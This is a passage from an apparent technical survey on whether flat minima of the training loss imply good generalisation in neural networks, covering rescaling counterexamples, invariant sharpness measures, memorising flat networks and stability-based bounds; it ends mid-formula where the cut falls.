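For w > 0, the model f(x) = a·relu(wx), where relu(z) is the larger of z and 0, has training loss ½(aw − 1)² on the single example x = y = 1, so every point with aw = 1 is an interpolating minimum. At these minima, the gradient of the output with respect to (a, w) is (w, a), so the Hessian of the loss has one nonzero eigenvalue, a² + w², which is also its trace. The trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), yet both points define the same function, relu(x), and have the same test loss on any data.

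The same trick works in any ReLU network, because relu(αz) = α·relu(z) for positive α. Dinh and colleagues prove that if a minimum of a two-layer ReLU network has a nonzero Hessian, another minimum computes the same function and has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. In deeper networks, we can shrink every layer except the smallest and enlarge the smallest to compensate. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has m weights, at least r − m eigenvalues then grow without limit. At an interpolating minimum with one output, r is at most the number of training examples n, so this result is informative only if n exceeds m.

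Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of a flat minimum as a large connected region where the error is nearly constant also fails. In the one-example model, the region with training loss below 0.005 is the strip between the curves aw = 0.9 and aw = 1.1. Its area between w = 1 and w = 10 is about 0.46, and each further factor of 10 in w adds the same amount, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues show that the volume is infinite at every minimum of a two-layer ReLU network in which neither layer is zero, so all such minima are equally flat by this definition.

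The largest rise in loss within a distance of 0.1 is 0.011 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1). The ball around the second point reaches (10, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem for Keskar and colleagues' variant of this measure, which searches only a random subspace.

The construction refutes the claim that models generalise well only at flat minima. It also shows that raw sharpness cannot rank arbitrary models by test error. But it does not refute the claim that flatness is enough for good generalisation, because rescaling can increase the trace a² + w² without limit but cannot bring it below 2aw = 2. A similar limit applies to a two-layer ReLU network in which the two layers' parts of the Hessian have traces T₁ and T₂. Multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α changes the total trace to T₁/α² + α²T₂, which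 is never below 2√(T₁T₂). Rescaling alone therefore cannot make a function that generalises badly look very flat unless this lower limit is small.

The construction also does not show that training ends at such points. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 cannot settle near (10, 0.1), because each step multiplies a small displacement along the top eigenvector by 1 − 0.1 × 100.01, or about −9.

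The lower limit on curvature disappears in networks with normalised weights. Weight normalisation writes a weight vector as s·v/‖v‖ and trains the length s and the vector v separately. Making v ten times longer leaves the function unchanged and divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Rescaling can therefore flatten a minimum as well as sharpen it, so low curvature with respect to v does not guarantee low test error.

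### Other changes of coordinates

Dinh and colleagues also consider arbitrary changes of coordinates. Suppose we write the parameters as θ = g(ψ), where g is smooth and invertible, and train ψ instead. If J is the matrix of derivatives of g, the Hessian H at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ. The model can still represent the same functions, but we can choose J to give a minimum almost any curvature.

For example, take a loss with one parameter and two equally curved minima, at θ = 0 and θ = 1. Let the new coordinate be ψ = θ√(θ² + 0.01). Near θ = 0, ψ changes a tenth as fast as θ, so the curvature there increases by a factor of 100. Near θ = 1, ψ changes about twice as fast as θ, so the curvature falls by a factor of about 4. The first minimum is now about 400 times as sharp as the second.

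Curvature depends on the coordinates used for the parameters, so any general law linking it to test error would have to be stated for particular coordinates. This is a strong objection to such a law, but a weak one to a correlation among networks of one architecture that were all trained in the same coordinates. Measuring how sensitive the output is to the input has a similar problem, because if we divide all the inputs by 10 before training, the equivalent network has input gradients ten times as large.

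### Perturbations scaled to the weights

The simplest reply to the rescaling argument is to measure perturbations relative to the weights. Kwon and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name adaptive sharpness. It is the largest value of L_n(θ + δ) − L_n(θ) over perturbations with

Σ (δₖ/θₖ)² ≤ ρ².

In the one-example model, the perturbed weights are a(1 + s) and w(1 + t), with s² + t² ≤ ρ². At any minimum the output becomes (1 + s)(1 + t), which does not depend on a or w. Adaptive sharpness is therefore the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) for every ρ, and equals 0.011 at ρ = 0.1. For small ρ it is approximately (ρ²/2)λmax(DHD), where D is the diagonal matrix of absolute weights. Every entry of DHD is 1 at both points, so its largest eigenvalue is 2.

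Adaptive sharpness does not change under any function-preserving change that multiplies each weight by its own positive factor, including the rescaling of a single hidden unit. But scaling by the weights makes it depend on rotations that leave both the function and the ordinary trace unchanged. Consider a linear network with two hidden units, f(x) = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)x, and the same training example. The weights a = w = (1, 0) and a = w = (0.71, 0.71) give the same function and are related by a rotation. The ordinary trace is 2 in both cases, but the top eigenvalue of DHD falls from 2 to 1.

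In *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) multiply each layer's curvature by the squared norm of its weights, ‖W‖². They take the curvature to be either the largest eigenvalue, λmax, or the trace of that layer's block of the Hessian. In the one-example model, both versions of the measure equal a²w² = 1 for each layer. When Petzka and colleagues randomly rescaled the layers of trained image classifiers, these products did not change, while the plain Hessian measures lost most of their correlation with the gap.

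These products still depend on the scale of individual hidden units. Suppose the last layer has weights (1, 1) and receives features (1, 1) on the only training example. Its squared norm and trace are both 2, so their product is 4. If we multiply the first feature by 10 and divide its weight by 10, the function is unchanged but the product rises to 1.01 × 101, or about 102.

Petzka and colleagues also propose wᵀHw for the incoming weights w of each neuron, which removes this dependence but can lose too much information. For a single linear output without a bias, H = (1/n) Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ, where φᵢ holds the features of example i, so wᵀHw is the average squared output on the training set. At an interpolating minimum, this equals the average of yᵢ², whether the network memorised the data or learned the rule.

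### Relative flatness and the role of the labels

*Relative flatness* extends the layer product to layers with several output units. As Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, define it for a layer with rows w₁, w₂, …,

κ = Σ (w_s·w_t) trace(H_st),

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows and H_st holds the second derivatives with respect to one weight from each row. With one row, κ is ‖w‖² trace(H). It is invariant to rescaling whole layers and most single units. The exceptions are the units that feed the chosen layer, and Petzka and colleagues deal with these by first rescaling each feature according to its spread over the sample.

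There is a reason to multiply by the norm beyond invariance. If φ is the vector of features entering the layer and A is any square matrix, then

(W + WA)φ = W(φ + Aφ).

Changing the weights in proportion to themselves therefore has the same effect as changing the features. If such changes hardly raise the training loss, the network gives nearly the same output for slightly different features. When A is δ times a random rotation or reflection and φ has m coordinates, the loss at a minimum rises on average by (δ²/2m)κ, up to terms of order δ³.

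Relative flatness helps on new data only if nearby features have the same label and the training examples represent the whole distribution. Petzka and colleagues tested the label condition on synthetic datasets of 500 points, with 100 datasets for each distance between the classes. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap as the classes moved apart. The correlation disappeared when nearby points often had different labels.

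They also prove a bound on the gap that shrinks as n^(−2/(4+m)), where n is the number of training examples and m is the number of features. Halving the bound takes 2⁷ = 128 times as much data with 10 features and 2⁵² times as much with 100. Part of the bound does not contain κ and would remain even at a perfectly flat minimum. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why flatness could matter than for predicting the error of a real network.

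### Dividing by the Fisher matrix

In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) try to answer both of Dinh's arguments with one measure, tr(F⁻¹H), where F is the Fisher matrix. A change of coordinates turns H into JᵀHJ and F into JᵀFJ, so F⁻¹H becomes J⁻¹F⁻¹HJ, which has the same trace. The measure therefore stays the same under every smooth change of coordinates, including rescaling.

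But the proof needs F to be invertible, and rescaling symmetry prevents that. Moving along the curve aw = 1 does not change the output, so F has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out in 2017 that the symmetry makes such a metric singular.

We could leave out the directions where F is zero. For squared loss, if we treat the model as a Gaussian with variance 1 and compute F on the training inputs, F equals H at every interpolating minimum. The measure is then just the number of nonzero eigenvalues of H, which is usually n. It would be 1 everywhere on the curve aw = 1 and for any other model that fits one example with a nonzero gradient.

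In practice, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonals of F and H, and add a small constant λ to each diagonal entry of F before dividing. Rescaling a layer changes the two diagonals by the same factor, so the ratio would be invariant without λ. With λ = 0.1, the measure is 1.82 at (1, 1) and 1.09 at (10, 0.1). They acknowledge that their estimate is only approximately invariant. For classifiers of handwritten digits, their estimate was roughly 500 times the ordinary trace at each of three batch sizes, so the networks had the same order under both measures.

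Ahmed and colleagues also derive a PAC-Bayes bound, which they interpret as showing that flatter minima generalise better. But sharpness is in the denominator of the formula, so the bound shrinks as sharpness increases. The smallest eigenvalue of F is also in the denominator, which makes the bound infinite whenever a rescaling symmetry is present.

### Treating equivalent weights as one point

Another approach merges all parameter settings that a symmetry connects. In the one-example model, every pair (a, w) with the same positive product becomes a single point q = aw, and the loss is ½(q − 1)². The curvature at the minimum is 1, whichever pair training found. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian on this merged space, or quotient. For squared loss at an interpolating minimum, this trace is the average squared length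 of the output gradients, measured on the quotient.

The quotient removes the symmetry completely but does not determine how to measure distance. If the target is 10 instead of 1, the curvature at the minimum is 1 when we measure distance by q and 100 when we measure it by log q. Miyagawa assumes a metric fixed in advance, so the argument from general changes of coordinates still applies to the choice of metric.

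Miyagawa proves that low quotient flatness values limit how steeply the output varies with the input at the training examples. The theorem turns this into a bound on test error by assuming that most new inputs lie within a small distance ε of a training input, that the target function has a limited slope, and that the network is linear within each of these neighbourhoods. For data spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with side 1, covering the cube at ε = 0.1 requires at least 5¹⁰ (about 10 million) examples. Miyagawa's test avoids this problem by drawing the new inputs from small balls around 25 training points in four dimensions. All 28 networks that fitted the data had test errors below the bound, but the test does not show whether real data meet the covering assumption.

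The theory does not cover cross-entropy, because the residual term in the Hessian does not vanish, and it does not fully cover permutations of hidden units. Permutations matter less for sharpness, because reordering the parameters does not change the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

### The scale of the outputs

The earlier problem with cross-entropy remains even when a measure is invariant to rescaling. Scaling up a classifier's raw outputs, called logits, lowers the measured sharpness without changing the predicted classes. For the two-class classifier a·relu(wx), let z = aw be the logit of the correct class on the only training example. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), with second derivative e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))². The trace of DHD, the adaptive version of the trace, is 2z² times this derivative. Doubling the logit from z = 5 to z = 10 reduces this trace from 0.33 to 0.009, a factor of 37, although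 rescaling cannot change it.

This change alters the test loss, so a measure that is invariant only to function-preserving changes should not be invariant to it. But the change can mislead anyone who uses sharpness to predict the error rate. Dividing the Hessian H by the Fisher matrix F largely removes the effect, because F shrinks along with H, but it also removes most of the other information in the curvature.

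### Flat networks that memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, ask whether the flattest interpolating minima, those with the smallest Hessian trace, always generalise. They compare different functions, whereas rescaling arguments compare two parameter settings for the same function, so a sharpness measure that is invariant to rescaling does not by itself answer their argument.

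Wen and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss on 100 examples. Each input has d = 30 coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the label is the product of the first two. They used SAM with one example per batch, a version that theory links to a small trace of the Hessian.

| Architecture | Do all the flattest minima generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
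| No biases | Yes, with enough data | Yes |
| Hidden units divided by their typical size over the training set | Yes, for a special kind of training set | Yes |
| Biases in the first layer | No | No |
| Biases, with hidden activations divided by their joint length | No | Yes |

The last two architectures have memorising networks among their flattest minima. To see why, we can calculate the smallest possible trace for a network with biases. Treat the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so that each input has length √(d + 1). Let hⱼ be the activation of hidden unit j on one example and vⱼ its output weight. With the loss ½(f − y)², this example contributes

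Σ [vⱼ²(d + 1) + hⱼ²]

to the average that makes up the trace, where the sum runs over the active units. Since A² + B² is at least 2AB, the contribution is at least 2√(d + 1) Σ |vⱼhⱼ|. The output is Σ vⱼhⱼ, and it must be 1 or −1, so the trace is at least 2√(d + 1). For d = 30 this is 11.1.

One network that reaches the minimum has four hidden units, each detecting a different combination of the first two coordinates. The unit for (1, 1), for example, is s·relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with s = (d + 1)^(1/4), and its output weight is 1/s. Exactly one unit is active on each input, and the network's output is always correct.

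Another has one hidden unit for every training example. For example i, the unit is

s·relu(xᵢ·x − d + 1), with output weight yᵢ/s.

The inner product xᵢ·x is d when x = xᵢ and at most d − 2 at every other corner, so the unit responds only to its own example. This network also has a trace of 11.1, but it outputs 0 on every input outside the training set, which contains only 100 of about a billion possible inputs. The trace depends on how strongly the active units respond to the training examples and does not depend on how many other inputs activate them.

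This construction is impossible without biases. A unit relu(w·x) is active on either x or −x unless w·x is zero, so it usually responds to half of all inputs. Wen and colleagues show that a small trace then limits the size of the weights. With a multiple of d log d examples, every flattest minimum has expected squared error at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. They note that networks in the neural tangent kernel regime need on the order of d² examples for the same task.

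In experiments on networks with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test performance was much worse and began to decline after 4,000 epochs. The same happened with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. In the network with normalised activations, SAM generalised almost perfectly, even though equally flat memorising minima exist. Minimising the trace cannot explain that success, because the trace is no lower at the solution SAM found than at the memorising ones.

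Adaptive sharpness, measured here by the trace of DHD, may be lower for either kind of network, depending on details that have little to do with test error. The trace is 4 for the four-unit network and 872 for the memorising network, mainly because of the large biases. But a memorising unit needs to exclude only the other training examples, not every other corner of the cube. If no other training input has an inner product above 16 with xᵢ, we can use a threshold of 16, which lowers that example's contribution to about 2.5 without changing the ordinary trace.

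Including the size of the weights works better here. With the prior centred at zero, the quantity R√(trace(H)/n) from the PAC-Bayes bounds is 2.7 for the four-unit network and 232 for the original memorising network. Neither value gives a useful guarantee, but their order is correct because the memorising network's weights are much further from zero.

### A perfectly flat minimum in a convex problem

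Flat minima can generalize poorly even without the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) shows that this can happen when the loss on every example is convex and smooth, and the minimum is flat in the strongest sense, with zero training loss throughout a ball of positive radius around it.

The construction starts with the loss ½ Σ zₖwₖ², where each example z has 2ⁿ coordinates, n is the sample size, and each coordinate is independently 0 or 1 with equal chance. An example therefore penalises only the weights whose coordinates are 1. A given coordinate is 0 in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that at least one coordinate is 0 in every example is more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If I is such a coordinate, the training loss does not depend on w_I, and setting w_I = 1 and the other weights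 to 0 gives a training loss of 0. On new data, coordinate I is 1 half the time, so the population loss is ¼.

This minimum is not yet flat in every direction, because the training examples do penalise the other weights. Schliserman and colleagues therefore add one more weight, w_p, which every example penalises, and change the loss to

½ max(√(Σ zₖwₖ² + w_p²) − ρ₀, 0)².

An example now has zero loss unless the penalised part of w is longer than ρ₀, where ρ₀ ≤ ½. The training loss is zero throughout the ball of radius ρ₀ around the point with w_I = 1, but the population loss at that point is ¼(1 − ρ₀)², which is at least 1/16 for every n.

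The point with w_p = ρ₀ and all other weights zero has zero population loss. It lies on the edge of the flat region, and a step of length t outward raises the loss by t²/2, the fastest rise that the smoothness condition allows. This sharp minimum is therefore optimal, unlike the bad flat one. The problem also has a flat minimum at w = 0 that generalises perfectly, and flatness alone does not distinguish it from the bad one.

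The counterexample requires the number of dimensions to grow exponentially with n. With 1,024 coordinates, the probability that at least one coordinate is 0 in every example is 63% at n = 10 but less than 0.1% at n = 20. For a fixed number of dimensions, the counterexample therefore disappears quickly as n grows, as we would expect from the concentration bounds for gradients. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether a similar construction can work in far fewer dimensions.

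### Sharpness-aware algorithms on the same kind of problem

A training algorithm might still avoid the flat minima that have high test error. Schliserman and colleagues study two algorithms proposed by Foret and colleagues. Sharpness-aware gradient descent finds the point of highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, then updates the weights using the gradient at that point. SAM, the version used in practice, approximates that point by moving a distance ρ from the current weights along the gradient.

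For sharpness-aware gradient descent with step size η and T steps, they construct problems where, with probability at least ½, the excess population loss is at least a constant times

η²(ρ − ρ₀)²T.

The theorem requires ρ to exceed the flat radius ρ₀ by enough, and η(ρ − ρ₀) to be at most 1/√T. If η is constant and ρ − ρ₀ is about 1/√T, the excess loss does not shrink, even though the algorithm reaches a flat minimum of the training loss.

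The proof starts training at w = 0, which is flat and has zero population loss. Ordinary gradient descent would stay there. The sharpness-aware version searches for the worst direction, and the problem contains a direction that is among the worst for the whole sample but leads to a bad solution. One step moves the weights only η(ρ − ρ₀) in that direction, so the construction repeats the problem in T perpendicular subspaces. With η = 0.25, ρ − ρ₀ = 0.04 and T = 10,000, each step has length 0.01. Because the steps are perpendicular, together they move the weights a distance of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The construction needs 2ⁿT dimensions, or about 10 million even for n = 10.

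For SAM, the lower bound is a constant times η²ρ²T, with probability at least ⅓. It applies to problems with no flat ball around the minimum (ρ₀ = 0). SAM always scales its search step to length ρ, so even a tiny gradient can lead to a substantial move towards a bad solution. A separate one-dimensional example shows that SAM can also end at a sharp minimum when a flat one exists. Schliserman and colleagues prove upper bounds for both algorithms that have an extra term of order ηρ²T compared with ordinary gradient descent. Gradient descent achieves an error of order 1/n in this setting.

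### How much the special constructions prove

The convex examples are largely unlike the problems people train on. With 30 training examples, the construction already needs over a billion parameters. The result for sharpness-aware gradient descent also relies on a tie between many equally bad directions, and the proof lets the algorithm choose the harmful one every time. Schliserman and colleagues describe their results as worst cases, and in their ICML summary of *Flat Minima and Generalization* they say that the findings do not make flatness useless. The results do rule out using smoothness, convexity and flatness alone to prove that a flat minimum generalises at a rate that does not depend on the dimension.

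The reply is less convincing against Wen and colleagues. Their networks are small but ordinary, 100 examples are enough, and SAM finds the bad solution without a tie-breaking rule. The memorising construction also works on continuous data whenever every training input is a corner of the convex hull of the sample, the smallest convex region that contains it. This is always true of distinct points on a sphere. On a sphere, each hidden unit can respond to an arbitrarily small patch, so the network can output zero on nearly all new inputs however large n is. However, the evidence that SAM finds memorising solutions comes from tasks much simpler than the ones people train large networks on.

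A theorem that derives low test error from flatness must therefore restrict the model or the data enough to rule out units that respond to only one training example. Removing the network's biases was enough when the label was the product of two input coordinates.

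## Models in which flat minima provably generalise

Flatness provably implies low test error in some models, but each result assumes a particular architecture and input distribution. Most of these results start from the fact that gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size.

### The step size limits the curvature

Gradient descent with step size η moves the parameters from θ to θ − η∇L_n(θ). Near a minimum θ̂ the gradient is approximately H(θ − θ̂), so each step multiplies the displacement θ − θ̂ by the matrix I − ηH. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λₖ, this amounts to multiplying by 1 − ηλₖ. The displacement stays bounded only if every such factor lies between −1 and 1. No eigenvalue is negative at a minimum, so the condition becomes

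λmax ≤ 2/η.

A minimum that satisfies this condition is called stable. In the toy model, λmax is 5 at (2, 1, 1) and 16.25 at (4, ½, 1), so the first point is stable for step sizes up to 0.4 and the second only up to 0.123. The flattest interpolating minimum, at a = b = √2, has λmax = 4, so gradient descent with a step size above 0.5 cannot settle at any interpolating minimum of this model.

In practice, λmax tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η when gradient descent uses the full training set at every step, a regime known as the edge of stability (*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, 2026). The theorems below use only the inequality λmax ≤ 2/η, so they also cover points that are not minima, but they do not show that training reaches a low loss.

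### Low curvature limits bending

Take a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ vⱼ relu(wⱼx + bⱼ) + β.

The graph of a ReLU network f with one input and one hidden layer consists of straight pieces. Hidden unit j switches on or off at tⱼ = −bⱼ/wⱼ, where the slope of f changes by |vⱼwⱼ|. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang et al., 2024) shows that low curvature of the training loss limits these changes of slope, building on earlier work that assumed the network fits the training data exactly.

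At an interpolating minimum, the curvature along a unit vector u is the average of (gᵢ·u)², where gᵢ is the output gradient on example i. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so this curvature is at least (ḡ·u)², where ḡ is the mean gradient. Choosing u along ḡ gives λmax ≥ ‖ḡ‖².

The component of ḡ for the output bias β is 1. Suppose unit j is active on a fraction q of the examples, and let μ be the mean input among them. The component of ḡ for vⱼ then has size q|wⱼ||μ − tⱼ|, and the components for wⱼ and bⱼ together have length q|vⱼ|√(1 + μ²). Since A² + B² is at least 2AB,

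λmax ≥ 1 + 2 Σ |vⱼwⱼ| G(tⱼ), with G(tⱼ) = q² |μ − tⱼ| √(1 + μ²).

At a stable minimum, the weighted sum of slope changes is therefore at most 1/η − ½. If the fit is not exact, this bound increases by x_max √(2L_n), where x_max is the larger of 1 and the largest input size. The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units.

The weight G makes the limit strict in the middle of the data and loose at the edges. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1]. A unit that is active to the right of t is active on half the examples at t = 0, where G is 0.14, and on 5% of them at t = 0.9, where G is 0.00017. With η = 0.4 and an exact fit, the weighted sum is at most 2. The slope can then change by up to 14 at t = 0, compared with about 11,600 at t = 0.9.

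### Noisy labels in one dimension

A function that fits noisy labels exactly must change slope a lot. Suppose n inputs are equally spaced on [−1, 1], the true function is zero, and the labels are noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 2/n apart and their labels differ by about σ, so the fitted slopes are of order σn. The slope changes by about this much near most of the n inputs, so the sizes of these changes add up to order σn².

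Qiao and colleagues prove that the weighted total is also of order σn², so λmax at an interpolating minimum grows at least as fast as n². Gradient descent can therefore settle at such a minimum only if the step size is of order 1/n² or smaller.

Stable minima also have a small generalisation gap inside the range of the data. The proof resembles the covering argument for parameters, but covers functions instead. To come within ε of every function with limited bending, we need a list of functions whose length has a logarithm of order ε^(−1/2), however many parameters the network has. A union bound over the list limits the gap to about

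ε + ε^(−1/4)/√n.

The two terms are equal at ε = n^(−2/5), which is the rate of the bound, so halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as much data.

For regression with noisy labels, Qiao and colleagues bound the mean squared distance from the true function by a multiple of n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate for functions with limited bending. Kernel methods, including networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, cannot converge faster than n^(−2/3) in the worst case.

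The n^(−4/5) rate requires the network to fit the training data at least as well as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent fits the data this well, but it did in their simulations. The theorem also leaves out the edges of the data, where G is close to zero. For evenly spread inputs, it covers the middle two thirds of the range.

The error bound is proportional to η^(−2/5), where η is the step size, so doubling η lowers the bound by about 24%. But if η is too large, no stable function bends enough to follow the true function, and the assumption about the training fit fails.

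### More input dimensions

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the limit on how much the learned function can bend to networks with several inputs that fit their data exactly. It also shows that a stable network with two hidden layers can represent a function that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate well.

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of an exact fit and works out what the limit implies for new data. It takes inputs spread evenly over the unit ball in d dimensions. A hidden unit switches on at a flat boundary a distance t from the centre, and the weight on it is of order (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.5, this factor is 0.125 in one dimension and 0.00024 in ten.

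With high probability, the gap of every stable network is at most of order

n^(−1/(2d+2)),

up to logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 2^(2d+2) times as much data, which is 16 times as much at d = 1 and about 4.2 million times at d = 10. The bound is weaker at d = 1 than the n^(−2/5) of Qiao and colleagues because it covers the whole range of the data, including the edges.

Some dependence on d is unavoidable. Liang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order n^(−2/(d+1)) for the worst stable network and data distribution, and it holds for any method of estimating the population loss from the sample. Halving this lower bound takes about 45 times as much data at d = 10 and about 10¹⁵ times as much at d = 100. The upper and lower bounds are far apart, so the amount of data needed at d = 10 could be anywhere between them, but it grows exponentially with d either way. For networks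 with small weights, such as weight decay produces, the bound on the gap is about n^(−1/4) in every dimension, so halving it always takes 16 times as much data.

### Large weights on rarely active units

The weight G contains the factor q², where q is the fraction of examples on which a unit is active. A unit active on 1% of the examples can therefore have weights thousands of times larger than one active on half of them, with the same curvature.

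Such units are easy to find in high dimensions. In one dimension, a quarter of the inputs lie beyond 0.5 in a given direction. In ten dimensions about 4% do, and in 100 dimensions fewer than one in 10 million. The number of directions whose outer caps do not overlap also grows exponentially with d. A network can place one unit on each cap and fit the noise there with almost no effect on λmax. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, and their lower bound uses networks built this way.

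They also looked for it in networks with 2,048 hidden units, trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. The noise had variance 1.

| Training | Share of examples on which a unit is active | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.9, no weight decay | at most 10% | 1.105 |
| Step size 0.01, weight decay 0.1 | all units remain active | 0.055 |

With the large step size, λmax oscillated around 2/η, or about 2.2, so the network was as flat as the theory requires. The errors appear to measure the distance from the noiseless target at the training inputs, because Liang and colleagues describe 1.105 as matching the noise level. On this measure, a network that reproduces every noisy label scores about 1, so the large-step network memorised the noise. The comparison shows that a flat solution can overfit, but not that flatness caused the overfitting, because the two runs differ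 in both step size and weight decay.

In a separate experiment with 32 to 512 examples, Liang and colleagues found that at d = 5 the error fell roughly as n^(−0.1) without weight decay and faster than n^(−0.5) with it. At those rates, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data without weight decay and at most four times as much with it.

### The shape of the data

Evenly filled balls are an unfavourable case, and real inputs usually have more structure. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, consider inputs that lie on a few m-dimensional balls inside a d-dimensional space. The exponent in the gap bound then depends on m and not on d:

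n^(−1/(2m+4)).

For inputs on a set of lines, where m = 1, halving the main term takes 64 times as much data, even if the lines lie in a 500-dimensional space. A hidden unit can divide a line at only one point, so isolating a few examples is much harder.

The bounds get worse as inputs move from the centre of a ball towards its surface. If all inputs lie on the sphere, no guarantee is possible for networks with biases, because a separate hidden unit can again isolate each training example. Let the unit for example i have output weight 1 or −1, and hidden weights and a bias that make it active only on xᵢ, with activation |yᵢ| there. The gradient on that example, leaving out the output bias, has squared length yᵢ² + 2. Gradients on different examples involve different units, so they are perpendicular, and the nonzero eigenvalues of H are (yᵢ² + 2)/n.

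If no label exceeds D in size, λmax is therefore at most (D² + 2)/n, plus at most 1 for the output bias. With D = 1 and n = 1,000, this bound is 1.003, so gradient descent could settle at the memorising network with any step size up to 1.99. The trace is much larger and does not fall as n grows, because it equals the average of yᵢ² + 3. Whether this network counts as flat therefore depends heavily on the sharpness measure, although the memorising networks of Wen and colleagues show that a small trace does not guarantee generalisation either.

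In an experiment with 50 input dimensions and noise of variance 1, the mean squared difference between the network's outputs and the noiseless target at the training inputs was 1.02 for inputs on a sphere and 0.07 for inputs on 20 lines. Most units were active on less than 10% of the examples on the sphere, while many were active on 10% to 40% of those on the lines. Liang and colleagues also trained networks on 30,000 handwritten digits, with labels from a fixed function plus noise. Gradient descent resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps on the digits, but soon fitted the noise when the inputs were Gaussian and the function was the same.

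### Logistic loss

These theorems use the squared loss, for which fitting noise in one dimension requires high curvature. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that this fails for the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. Take n equally spaced inputs with any labels, including random ones. Some network classifies every example correctly with a logit of size γ, and its λmax is at most of order

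(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

Ignoring constants, this is 4.5 for n = 100 and γ = 10, but 0.0004 for γ = 20. Confident predictions make the loss flat, as in the earlier example with scaled-up outputs. Flatness alone therefore cannot rule out memorisation, even with a single input.

The curvature weights each example by the second derivative of its loss, which peaks at ¼ when the logit is zero and the network is most uncertain. It therefore still limits how much the function bends between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain inputs. Under further assumptions, Qiao and Wang prove that the excess population loss in a slightly smaller region falls as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors.

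The main assumption is that the network already generalises, meaning that its excess loss tends to zero, however slowly. Flatness then improves the rate. Qiao and Wang show that this assumption holds if the weights grow slowly enough with the sample size n and the network fits the data at least as well as the true function. In their simulations with 80 to 400 examples, gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to the memorising solutions, especially when n was large.

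### Recovering a low-rank matrix

For models that multiply matrices, the flattest minimum can recover the true matrix exactly. In *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) consider an unknown matrix M with d₁ rows, d₂ columns and a low rank r. Each training example gives the value of a weighted sum of M's entries, with known weights. The model is a product LRᵀ, where L and R have k columns each, and k may be much larger than r. Many products then fit the training data, but most of them give wrong predictions on new examples. Ding and colleagues call a minimum flat if its Hessian has the smallest trace among all interpolating minima, with a correction when d₁ and d₂ differ.

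A small example shows how flatness selects the right product. Suppose three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are known to be 1 and the fourth is unknown. With k = 2, the model can fit the three known entries and put any value x in the fourth place. For the average squared loss over the known entries, the smallest trace for a given x is

(2/3) √(8 + x² + 4|x − 1|).

This is 2.31 at x = 0, 2 at x = 1 and 2.67 at x = 2. The flattest minimum therefore has x = 1, the only value that gives the matrix rank one.

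The trace here is a weighted sum of the squared entries of L and R. For a given product, the smallest unweighted sum of squares is twice the product's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Penalising the nuclear norm favours matrices with few nonzero singular values, just as penalising absolute weights favours sparse vectors. The weights in the trace come from the measurements, so the flattest minimum usually differs from the one with the smallest nuclear norm, but Ding and colleagues show that it minimises a weighted version of that norm.

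If the weights in each measurement are independent standard Gaussian variables and n exceeds a constant multiple of r times the larger of d₁ and d₂, then with high probability every flat minimum satisfies LRᵀ = M exactly. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of rank 5, this threshold is a constant multiple of 5,000, while L and R together have 2 million parameters when k = 1,000. The threshold depends on the size and rank of M, so raising p by increasing k does not change it.

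The same holds for networks whose hidden units square their inputs, with fixed output weights of 1 or −1, because such a network computes xᵀMx for some matrix M. For matrix completion, where each example reveals one entry, Ding and colleagues prove only approximate recovery, and their result requires more entries than nuclear norm minimisation does. Their experiments suggest that recovery is exact in this case too.

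### The flattest interpolating networks

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, try to extend this result to other activations, including the ReLU. Their inputs have d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and there are only n = d training examples. The label depends on a few directions of the input, plus noise. One example is y = relu(θ*·x) + ξ, where θ* is an unknown unit vector. The network is

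f(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(θⱼ·x),

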